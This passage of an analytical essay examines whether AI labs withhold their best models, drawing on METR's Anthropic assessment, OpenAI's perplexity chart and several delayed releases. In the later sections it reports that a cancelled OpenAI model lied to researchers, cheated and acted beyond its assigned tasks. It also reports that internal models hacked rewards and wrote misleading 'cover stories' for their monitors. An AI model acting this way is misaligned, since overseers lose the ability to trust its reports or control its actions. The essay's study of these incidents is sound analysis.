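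The effects of testing and competition are hard to separate because a company in a hurry may test less. OpenAI gave its staff one week to test GPT-4o for catastrophic risks, and a shorter wait before release fits the argument from competition. With Astra, safety work made the wait longer. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of its plans to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI nevertheless began releasing Astra less than four weeks after that report. It is unclear whether the safeguards were nearly ready or OpenAI felt it could not wait.

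A company also needs enough chips to serve a new model's users. OpenAI decided to shut down Sora, its video app, partly to free computing power for Spud, according to The Decoder. If it had kept Sora open, GPT-5.5 might have come out later, even with the same rivals. OpenAI's monitoring now adds to the demand for chips. The company estimates that monitoring its models during training and testing takes about 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored, and it runs a similar system on customers' use of Astra.

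Large models are expensive to serve even when there are plenty of chips, so price competition may discourage companies from releasing them. Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI cut the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92% in the 20 months after GPT-4's release, and that many observers thought the leading companies' prices barely covered their running costs. A company in that market may not be able to charge enough for a huge model that is only slightly better. Mythos Preview was priced at $25 per million input tokens, five times the $5 charged for Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic gave hacking as the main reason for restricting Mythos Preview, but at that price it would have had far fewer customers anyway.

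The company can still sell a cheaper model trained with the expensive one's help, as Anthropic reportedly did with Claude 3.5 Opus. Anthropic had been expected to release Opus in 2024 as the largest model of its generation, but in October it released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead. The Algorithmic Bridge's *This Rumor About GPT-5 Changes Everything* collects reports about the unreleased model. On 11 November, Amodei said that Anthropic still planned to have a Claude 3.5 Opus. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had trained it and found it better than the previous Opus, but not by enough to justify its size and cost. But in December SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, wrote that the model had performed well, and that Anthropic had used it to generate training data for Sonnet and to help judge Sonnet's answers during training.

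The two reports disagree about how good the model was, but both give cost as the reason it wasn't sold. Anthropic has not confirmed the story, and Amodei contradicted an important part of it. In the January 2025 essay where he dated Sonnet's training, he denied that a larger or more expensive model had been involved in it. He may have meant the original June Sonnet, in which case SemiAnalysis could still be right about the October version.

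If SemiAnalysis is right, the public never got Anthropic's best model of 2024 but did get much of its benefit in a cheaper form. That would make the case a poor example of a company hiding its capabilities.

The Algorithmic Bridge also suggested, in what its author called "pure speculation", that OpenAI had already built GPT-5 and was keeping it internal for the same purpose. OpenAI released a model named GPT-5 that August, but outsiders can't tell whether he was right without knowing when OpenAI's staff first used it.

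## How far unreleased models are ahead of released ones

A model that waits weeks for release can be further ahead of the models already on sale than one that waits months. Two disclosures in November 2026 came close to measuring how far ahead unreleased models are. METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November, and OpenAI published a chart of its own models, including an unreleased one, on 22 November.

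### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They wanted to know whether the company's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to slow it down. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse data.

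The evaluators interviewed about 15 key staff and saw benchmark scores for internal models. They also saw figures on training efficiency, computing power, headcount and spending on AI agents, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and quotes the assessment at length. The interviews left out some particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic declined to provide relevant information. Two Anthropic researchers collected much of the data and commented on the work. METR also needed Anthropic's permission to publish the evidence.

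The data covered Anthropic's three unreleased models from 2026 and the older one from 2022. METR's report calls the recent ones Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which are not Anthropic's internal names. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. The 2022 model is mostly of historical interest, since any current Claude model would easily outperform it.

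METR compared models using AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index that the research group Epoch AI publishes. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online explainer, describes how Epoch's index places models and benchmarks on one scale, giving each model an ability score and each benchmark a difficulty score. In the simplest version, a model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get half of it right. The shared scale makes it possible to score a model that has been tested on only some of the benchmarks. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly private ones. Because the private and public results overlap very little, a score on Anthropic's scale can't be compared directly with one on Epoch's.

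An analyst can look for acceleration by fitting one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then dividing the second slope by the first. If scores rose by 10 points a year before the date and 19 points a year after it, the ratio is 1.9. METR's main estimate for Anthropic since October 2025 was also 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Put another way, METR found that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

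### How the unreleased models change the trend

Anthropic had already published a lower estimate of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR said its figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released.

A small change in a year's average, such as from 1.7 to 1.9, can reflect a large change in the year's last few months. Suppose, with invented figures, that scores used to rise by 10 points a year. For the first eight months after the break, they rise at 17 points a year, adding about 11 points. If the full year's total is 19 points, the last four months added nearly 8, a rate of 23 points a year, or 2.3 times the old pace. METR's fitted lines may not behave exactly like this, and both estimates lie well inside the confidence interval, so the difference between them could be noise.

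Mowshowitz thinks the shape of the graph is more informative. He says that scores for Anthropic's newer internal models have kept rising faster than the old rate. With only the public models, he argues, one could say that scores jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise rose at the old rate, which would put later models on a line parallel to the old one. Earlier in the year, even the jump was in doubt. Todd reported in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Mythos on the existing trend of Epoch's public index. Outsiders who studied the available data carefully could reasonably have concluded that nothing unusual was happening.

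| Estimate | Models included | Growth compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 system card | Anthropic's, without the newest unreleased ones | 1.7 times |
| METR, main estimate | Anthropic's, with the newest unreleased ones | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other ways of doing the analysis | Varied | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, all developers | Anthropic's and other companies' | 1.4 times |

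The estimate for all developers is the lowest of the three main figures, and Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered. The figures for Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, which would exaggerate the growth since then. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case its scores may be the better guide to real ability. The estimate may also be low simply because of missing data. METR had internal data from only one company for this assessment, so the estimate presumably left out the other companies' newest unreleased models, just as the Haiku 5.5 estimate left out Anthropic's.

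METR lists further reasons it could be overestimating or underestimating the acceleration. The index favours tasks with easily checked answers, and Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Both would make the acceleration look too large. On the other hand, some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated how much models' real-world effects were growing. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

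METR's evaluators had not expected to find a marked acceleration in progress, because progress depends so heavily on computing power and Anthropic's training compute had not been growing any faster than before. They now guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speedup. If so, the idea that a model can be too valuable to sell already applies to Anthropic to some extent.

In informal Slack polls at Anthropic, staff who used its most capable unreleased model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that gain with Mythos 5, an older model. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a more productive engineer doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The polls suggest that staff noticed a difference between the two models, but they don't show how big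 it was.

An AI company can do more than its customers even with the same model. Peter Wildeford, an AI forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes, says companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users. His figure is offhand, but comparing two models' scores misses this advantage.

### What Anthropic took out

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the missing material. The findings did depend on it to a large extent, because the redactions covered most of METR's best evidence, including its analysis of what might slow progress down. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but it could not clearly describe some of the redactions without revealing what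 it had agreed to leave out. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

METR therefore relied mainly on evidence that readers cannot see, rather than on the index scores they can. A reader who finds the scores unconvincing cannot tell whether the hidden evidence would be more persuasive. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than it should on such an important question. The evaluators disagreed about how to combine the evidence, although most of those who worked on the project accepted the estimate of about two.

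Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who defended the redactions as a way to avoid helping other developers go faster, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement adds some support for them, since he can see the redacted evidence. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and a claim that its technology is improving twice as fast could help the sale. NDTV reports that McCandlish promised a separate Anthropic analysis within weeks.

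Some critics doubted that Anthropic had been open enough even before METR's report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, although the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was.

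Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but preferred this report to none. He suggested that members of Congress should see the full version, and supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that they subpoena Anthropic. This would let some outsiders see the evidence and, as long as nobody leaked it, would address Anthropic's stated objection to competitors seeing it.

### OpenAI's measure

OpenAI published the chart even though its competitors could use it. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote in the accompanying post that the figures gave rivals "a clearer picture of where we stand", but that the industry urgently needed shared safety measures. He wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based partly on these figures, until they can monitor AI systems better.

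The figures are log-perplexities, which measure how well a model predicts text after pretraining. The model reads a text one token (word fragment) at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. To calculate its log-perplexity, take the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, average these logarithms over the text, and reverse the sign:

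L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

Here N is the number of tokens, and the perplexity is e^L. A lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. A model with a log-perplexity of 0.91 has a perplexity of about 2.5, so its uncertainty about each token is, on average, like that of a choice between two or three equally likely tokens.

OpenAI's test text is part of its internal code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes it as a fixed snapshot that OpenAI keeps out of training so that models can't memorise it. On this text, OpenAI reports about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki writes that the company had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year, and that groundbreaking results began when it switched to an unnamed model at about 0.76. He expects further new abilities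 at 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

Microsoft soon added its own figure, 0.819 for MAI-2 Base. The perplexities and probabilities in this table are calculated from the published log-perplexities.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | 44% |
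| OpenAI's model behind the mathematics results | About 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Pachocki's window for further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50 to 51% |

The ratio of two perplexities is e raised to the difference between their logs. GPT-4's log-perplexity is 0.15 higher than the mathematics model's, so its perplexity is about 16% higher (e^0.15 ≈ 1.16). This ratio multiplies across tokens, so the mathematics model gives the exact text of a typical 100-token passage a probability about 3.3 million times as high as GPT-4 does (e^15).

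A drop of a given size may also matter more as models improve. Log-perplexity has an unknown floor above zero, because some of any text is impossible to predict. If the floor is 0.60, GPT-4, at 0.91, is 0.31 above it, and a drop of 0.06 would remove about a fifth of its avoidable error. For a model at 0.76, the same drop would remove more than a third.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reproduces the chart, which runs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an internal model that is better still. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI described Astra as its newest frontier model on sale. Mowshowitz, in a later post, sees a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the internal model.

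Pachocki gives no scores for these two models in the text of his post, but his comments suggest limits. He associates scores below 0.8 with the new cybersecurity abilities that OpenAI had reported in Astra, so GPT-6.2 Astra probably scores below 0.8. He describes the window from 0.68 to 0.70 as still to come, so the internal model probably scores no lower than 0.70. If both inferences are right, the two models' scores differ by at most about 0.1, a difference in perplexity of about 11%. Even half of that gap would be more than half the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

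### Tokenizers, a small dataset and missing training

Companies split text into tokens differently, which makes their log-perplexities hard to compare. David Manheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026) that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its models look better on this measure. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, and the logarithms for the whole text add up to 910 for each. If one company splits the text into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200, the first model scores 0.91, the same as GPT-4, and the second scores 0.76 without being any better. Several OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this isn't hard.

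Microsoft made its perplexity results comparable with OpenAI's by using OpenAI's tokenizer and, with permission, its test data. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, said MAI-2 Base was roughly level with the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. MAI-2 Base's perplexity is about 6% higher than that of OpenAI's mathematics model. For companies with different tokenizers, he suggested calculating perplexity per byte of text instead of per token. They would also need shared test data, and Suleyman called Microsoft's access to OpenAI's dataset a special case. His figure helps show where a competitor stands, but a result for one model can't show the gap between Microsoft's released and unreleased models.

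Tokenizers may also affect OpenAI's own chart. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that it does not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape could be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI admits that the test set is small. The tokenizer change would matter less for comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with the internal model, assuming both use the same tokenizer. A small or unusual test set could still distort that comparison, since a model might improve at predicting OpenAI's code without improving as much at other things.

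The omission of post-training is more serious. Reasoning at length before answering makes a model far more capable, but it doesn't improve log-perplexity. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, and GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5. Anyone who judged by this measure alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025. The gap between the internal model and GPT-6.2 Astra could therefore be larger or smaller than the chart suggests. It could be larger if OpenAI has also improved its post-training, or smaller if OpenAI has done little post-training on the internal model yet, because much of the model's ability would then be unavailable even to staff.

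The score is also less closely tied to particular abilities than Pachocki's account might suggest. Mowshowitz accepts that the mathematics results arrived with the 0.76 model but doubts that the lower score necessarily caused them, because many other things were improving at the same time. In a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman warned that a developer under a limit could deliberately make its model worse at predicting the test text while barely harming the abilities it cares about. Manheim agreed that this was possible but thought most other measures would be easier to game. Stein-Perlman's point is a good objection to using the measure for a binding limit, but it applies less to figures that OpenAI published before any limit existed.

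### The size of the gap at two companies

The dates and METR's growth estimate suggest that Anthropic's best unreleased model was a few months' progress ahead of its best public one in early November. Anthropic finished Model 4 in September or October. If Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, was about as good as Model 2, which Anthropic finished in July, the gap was two or three months. If the best public model was still only about as good as Fable 5, released in June, the gap was more like three to five months. These estimates assume that Model 4 continued the trend, and Anthropic may have needed more weeks to make it usable for its staff.

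At 1.9 times the earlier pace, models improve as much in two to five months as they did in about four to nine months before October 2025. Model 2's wait of up to four months therefore left the public as far behind as a wait of up to seven or eight months would have at the pace of 2024 and 2025.

The chart is evidence of a clear improvement in pretraining at OpenAI, probably of no more than 0.1 in log-perplexity. This can't be reliably converted into a lead in months, because the chart dates models by their release or evaluation and the company's progress has been uneven. Pachocki notes a steep acceleration in 2026, which he attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only in small part to automation. The two companies' gaps also can't be ranked, because one is measured by benchmark scores and the other by how well models predict code.

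Neither disclosure covers the gap at Google, Meta, SpaceXAI or the Chinese developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published on 19 May, drew on internal models from Google and Meta, but it was about whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed. METR may therefore know more about the gaps at Google and Meta than it has published, though its information would now be more than half a year old.

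The other companies may also differ from Anthropic and OpenAI. A company might stay silent to protect a large hidden lead, or to avoid the embarrassment of having nothing better than its public models. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so outsiders can test those models thoroughly, but the tests don't show whether the company has a better one.

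## Models held back while rivals were close behind

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all held something back in 2026, a year when competition could well have forced releases. By late April, the four companies were selling models of almost equal ability. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1. The uncertainty in each score is larger than any of the differences between them.

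### Anthropic's spring and summer

On 7 April, Anthropic began a restricted release of Mythos Preview under the name Project Glasswing. Nine days later it began selling Opus 4.7, which scored only 0.9 points higher on Epoch AI's index than February's Opus 4.6. A week later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored about 2 points higher than Opus 4.7.

Anthropic could have responded with Mythos Preview but didn't. Most customers could compare only the models on sale, and Anthropic's were close enough to the top that a 2-point gap probably did the company little harm.

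On 9 June, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a model of similar ability. Later that month, the US government briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to an AFP report in Arab News. The government has since set up a voluntary process for vetting the most powerful models before release.

Model 2, one of the unreleased models that METR learned about, is harder to reconcile with the argument from competition. Anthropic finished it in July and still had not released it on 5 November, and no public reason is known. In the meantime, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Google released Gemini 4 Argon. If either was as capable as Model 2, then Anthropic clearly withheld Model 2 by the standard set out at the start. Outsiders can't tell whether either was, because they have no scores for Model 2 and its rivals on the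 same scale.

Anthropic did advertise what some of its internal models could do. In August, its *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) announced that "an unreleased research version of Claude" had made progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, an unproven conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The hypothesis says that certain solutions of an equation all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of these solutions, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. The timing would fit Model 2, but Anthropic didn't identify the model.

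By mid-November Anthropic was also selling Claude Fable 5.2. If it came out after 5 November, it could be one of the models METR had counted as unreleased.

### OpenAI drops a launch and Google delays one

OpenAI held back only GPT-6 Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, but it cancelled its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October. It was supposed to be a major improvement, especially at handling tasks without human help. But in internal tests it didn't follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks.

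OpenAI confirmed the decision in milder language, saying the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI also briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access.

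The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, went on sale on 17 November, 17 to 47 days later than GPT-6.1 would have, depending on the October date OpenAI had planned. Until then, customers had GPT-6 Astra, as well as GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which OpenAI had released the week before it cancelled GPT-6.1.

Google's delay was much shorter. On 30 September it gave Gemini 4 Argon only to vetted cybersecurity experts, to keep it away from hackers. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing capabilities at this level safely "requires a phased approach". Thirteen days later, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the wider release in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Vetted defenders still get a version with specialised cybersecurity abilities through the Fairwind programme, which Google is opening to hundreds of new participants, according to The News International's *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon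 is here*.

Meta also delayed a Muse model. In September, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave safety and security as the reason. The delay is hard to weigh as evidence without knowing the original launch date or how the model compared with its rivals.

| Model | What the company withheld | For how long | Stated reason | What rivals were selling | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
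| Claude Mythos Preview | The whole model, from all but selected organisations | 63 days, until Fable 5 | Hacking ability | GPT-5.4, then GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 offered similar ability, except for hacking |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | The whole model | July to at least 5 November | None known | GPT-6 Astra, then Gemini 4 Argon | Unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra | Its most advanced hacking abilities, from most users | From 3 September | Hacking ability | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6.2 Astra on sale with stricter filters |
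| GPT-6.1 Astra | The whole model | Never released | Poor at staying within its instructions | Claude Opus 5.5, then Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it on 17 November |
| Gemini 4 Argon | The whole model, from all but vetted experts | 13 days | Misuse by hackers | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 | On sale to paying users, with a special version for defenders |

These cases disprove the strong form of the claim if it is about particular models, since the public never got Mythos Preview or GPT-6.1 Astra. The claim holds up better if it is about levels of ability, because the public usually got models that were comparable, except at hacking, within weeks or a few months.

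### What employees told Axios

In *Scoop*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use instead of releasing them. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates, who said that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that these models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some wanted the companies to stop training new models, while others believed the problems were fixable.

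The sources described two problems in particular. Companies train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating to get the reward. Researchers also rely on models' written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for their monitors.

OpenAI told Axios it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models. The spokesperson added that the company might hold back "even when it costs us" and had already delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. Neither company disputed in its reply that the debates are taking place.

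More than two dozen people is a lot for a news story, but readers can't know what jobs they have, how many work at each company, or how many of their colleagues disagree. Worried employees are also more likely to talk to a reporter. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* notes that Axios reported employees' fear that executives would put profit first without giving any executive's response. Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear from these employees directly. Sworn testimony from even a few of them would be much more useful than anonymous quotations from many.

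"Far more powerful" is also vague. METR's findings suggest that Anthropic's best internal model was a few months ahead of its public ones in early November, a lead that only some people would call "far". Axios's example was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he had developed with an unreleased version of Claude. Eisenstadt and Metz wrote a few days earlier, in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, that the claim still awaited independent verification. But Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had checked the proof on his computer and knew of at least three other successful checks, so it may well be right. The proof is weaker evidence of what the model can do alone, because Alpöge worked on it too, although he said that Claude "far outpaced" him towards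 the end.

One solution some people favour is to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell products built on them to businesses, scientists and mathematicians. A company that cared only about money might choose the same policy if it thought its best model was too valuable to sell. Business Today also reports researchers' warning that testing and using these models internally is risky. If the main danger is that the company can't control the model, keeping it from the public solves only part of the problem.

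### Why the companies held back

Fear of misuse best explains why Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all restricted their models' hacking ability while selling most of what the models could do. A company protecting its commercial advantage would more likely restrict coding or research, which are worth far more to its rivals. The restrictions also let defenders use the models first. Google says early testers of Argon found a flaw, missed by other advanced models, that exposed sensitive personal information in software used by hospitals around the world.

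The risk of misuse explains a little less well why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview during its first 63 days, since it held back the whole model even though the danger came mainly from one ability. Anthropic may have needed that time to build the safeguards that Fable 5 came with. But those safeguards later also covered certain requests about building frontier AI models. Anthropic might refuse these because faster AI research is dangerous or because the people asking may work for its competitors, and the refusal looks the same either way.

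GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of a company withholding a model because it couldn't control it. OpenAI gave up a planned launch and got headlines about a model that lied, which would have been a poor cover for a commercial motive. But a model that exceeds its instructions and misdescribes its work is also a bad product. Customers who gave it access to their files would soon have complained, so OpenAI might have dropped the launch even if it didn't care about wider risks.

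Government pressure explains Fable 5's suspension in June and may have influenced later launches. OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay Astra, and Google voluntarily gave the US government early access to Argon. Google announced Argon's restrictions the day after its chief executive went to the White House to sign a voluntary accord on policing AI risks. But the vetting process can't explain why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, because it didn't exist yet.

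Serving cost doesn't explain much about why companies held these models back. Mythos Preview was expensive, but companies sell expensive models. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5% higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at a twentieth of the cost. If that is right, Fable 5.2 is very expensive to use, and Anthropic sells it anyway. If Argon's price reflects its serving cost, Google can't have withheld it for that reason either. Google launched Argon at $2 per million input tokens, compared with $8 for GPT-6.2 Astra, although it planned to double Argon's price on 30 November.

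GPT-6.2 Astra also beat GPT-6 Astra on the same test at less than a third of the cost. Dropping GPT-6.1 therefore left OpenAI with a cheaper product and, by its account, a safer one, which makes it harder to say how much the company sacrificed.

Commercial advantage is most plausible for Model 2, but only because no one has offered any of the other explanations for it. Anthropic's staff reported that its best internal model made them far more productive, so the company has an obvious use for such models. But Anthropic may have built Model 2 as an experiment, or found an undisclosed problem with it.

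There is some evidence that the other companies aren't keeping their best models to themselves. Google said that teams using Argon in its coding tool had increased the code submitted by AI agents by more than 35% and had to undo almost a third fewer changes. It still sold Argon to its competitors' programmers within two weeks. OpenAI says its own staff use GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model on public sale, by default, though they may use a better one for the hardest research.

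### Telling caution from self-interest

Companies can have both motives at once, and they naturally prefer to talk about caution. Their statements are therefore less useful evidence than their actions in cases where the two motives would lead to different decisions.

A company worried about losing control of a model should restrict its own staff's use of it as well as the public's, while a company that wants to keep an advantage would have its staff use the model as much as possible. OpenAI slowed its own progress when it paused training of its most capable systems in September, which is good evidence of real concern. Heavy internal use is weaker evidence of a competitive motive if the stated danger is hacking by strangers, because a company can reasonably trust its own engineers more than the public.

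Who gets access can also suggest why a company held a model back. Glasswing and Fairwind gave models to outside defenders, who could then see how good the models were. A company trying to hide its lead would avoid this, although it might still like the publicity. Excluding people who don't pay has less to do with safety. Free users still couldn't use Argon after its wider release, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. A subscription costs about $20 a month, which will not stop many criminals, so Google was more likely saving chips or trying to sell subscriptions.

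The best evidence would be a set of release conditions that the company published before it knew what its rivals would do. Outsiders could then see whether it released the model when the model met those conditions or when a rival launched something. As a partial substitute, OpenAI could fairly easily have independent testers run its last two Astra models, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2, on the same tests. If GPT-6.2 were much better at staying within its instructions, the safety explanation would look strong. If the testers found little difference, OpenAI would seem to have relaxed its standard, perhaps because Anthropic was days from selling shares to the public.

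### Whether it is easier to wait together

In the worked example, two companies could both hold back as long as each expected the other to. Something like this may have happened in September, when Meta explained its delay, OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra and Google restricted Argon, all within about two weeks. But each company had its own reasons, and nobody has shown that any of them waited because the others did.

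If the three leading developers were waiting for each other, they didn't wait long. Google had the weakest position and moved first. Sada El-Balad's *جوجل تطلق Gemini 4 Argon عالميا* reports that Argon scored below GPT-6 Astra on one coding test and below three competitors on another. Google had also cancelled its previous large model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, and The News International described Argon's release as an attempt to recover lost ground. A company in that position gains little by waiting, particularly when a better model is already on sale.

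With hacking, by contrast, no leading American developer openly sold its strongest abilities from April to November, even though several had such abilities and were competing fiercely for business customers. This is probably because release would bring a company a lot of public anger and government attention, but few customers who weren't already eligible for the restricted versions. If so, each company would hold back whatever the others did, without needing to trust them to do the same.

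This also shows a weakness in the standard, which counts a model as plainly withheld only if a rival releases an equally capable one. If every company holds back the same ability, none of them counts as withholding it.

The companies' leaders have asked for a more formal arrangement. In September Dario Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he argued that developers must slow how fast they improve their models without halting training. OpenAI's leaders agreed with the general idea. On 22 November Pachocki followed with his proposal for common limits, in the post that revealed OpenAI's log-perplexities. Five days earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model with a "high" rating for the ability to speed up AI development. The release is consistent with the proposal, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma can sincerely want everyone to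 hold back and still release its own model while nobody has agreed to do so.

Agreement on the plan seems distant. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no initial limit or date, and that researchers at Google DeepMind and the head of Microsoft's AI division had doubts about the measure. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that the plan doesn't specify what progress in monitoring would let developers go past a limit, or who would verify that progress. It also notes that Reuters' report mentioned no response from other developers. The plan would need Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI to accept the same measurements and limits.

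Anthropic's position is the oddest, since its chief executive had called for a slower pace two months earlier. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic prefers limits based on tests of what models can do but has not named a specific measure. He wants Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures, even if they can't yet be compared with OpenAI's. Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and pointed to Muse as evidence that a company could delay a model without such a slowdown.

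According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models*, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said that "we have to shut the labs down" if their models prove unsafe, but dismissed the fears as a distraction. Huang has a financial interest in the matter, because AI developers would need fewer of Nvidia's chips if they slowed down.

A joint slowdown could narrow the gap between companies' internal models and public ones if the companies slow progress, or widen it if they delay releases. Suppose each company's best internal model improves by 2 points a month and the public gets every model three months late, so the public is 6 points behind. If all the companies halve their rate of progress and keep the same delay, the gap shrinks to 3 points over the next three months. If they keep training at full speed but agree to wait six months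 before releasing each model, the gap grows to 12 points. Pachocki and Amodei are asking for slower progress. The internal-only policy that Axios described would be an extreme form of delayed release, unless the companies also stopped training better models.

### How much competition did bring out

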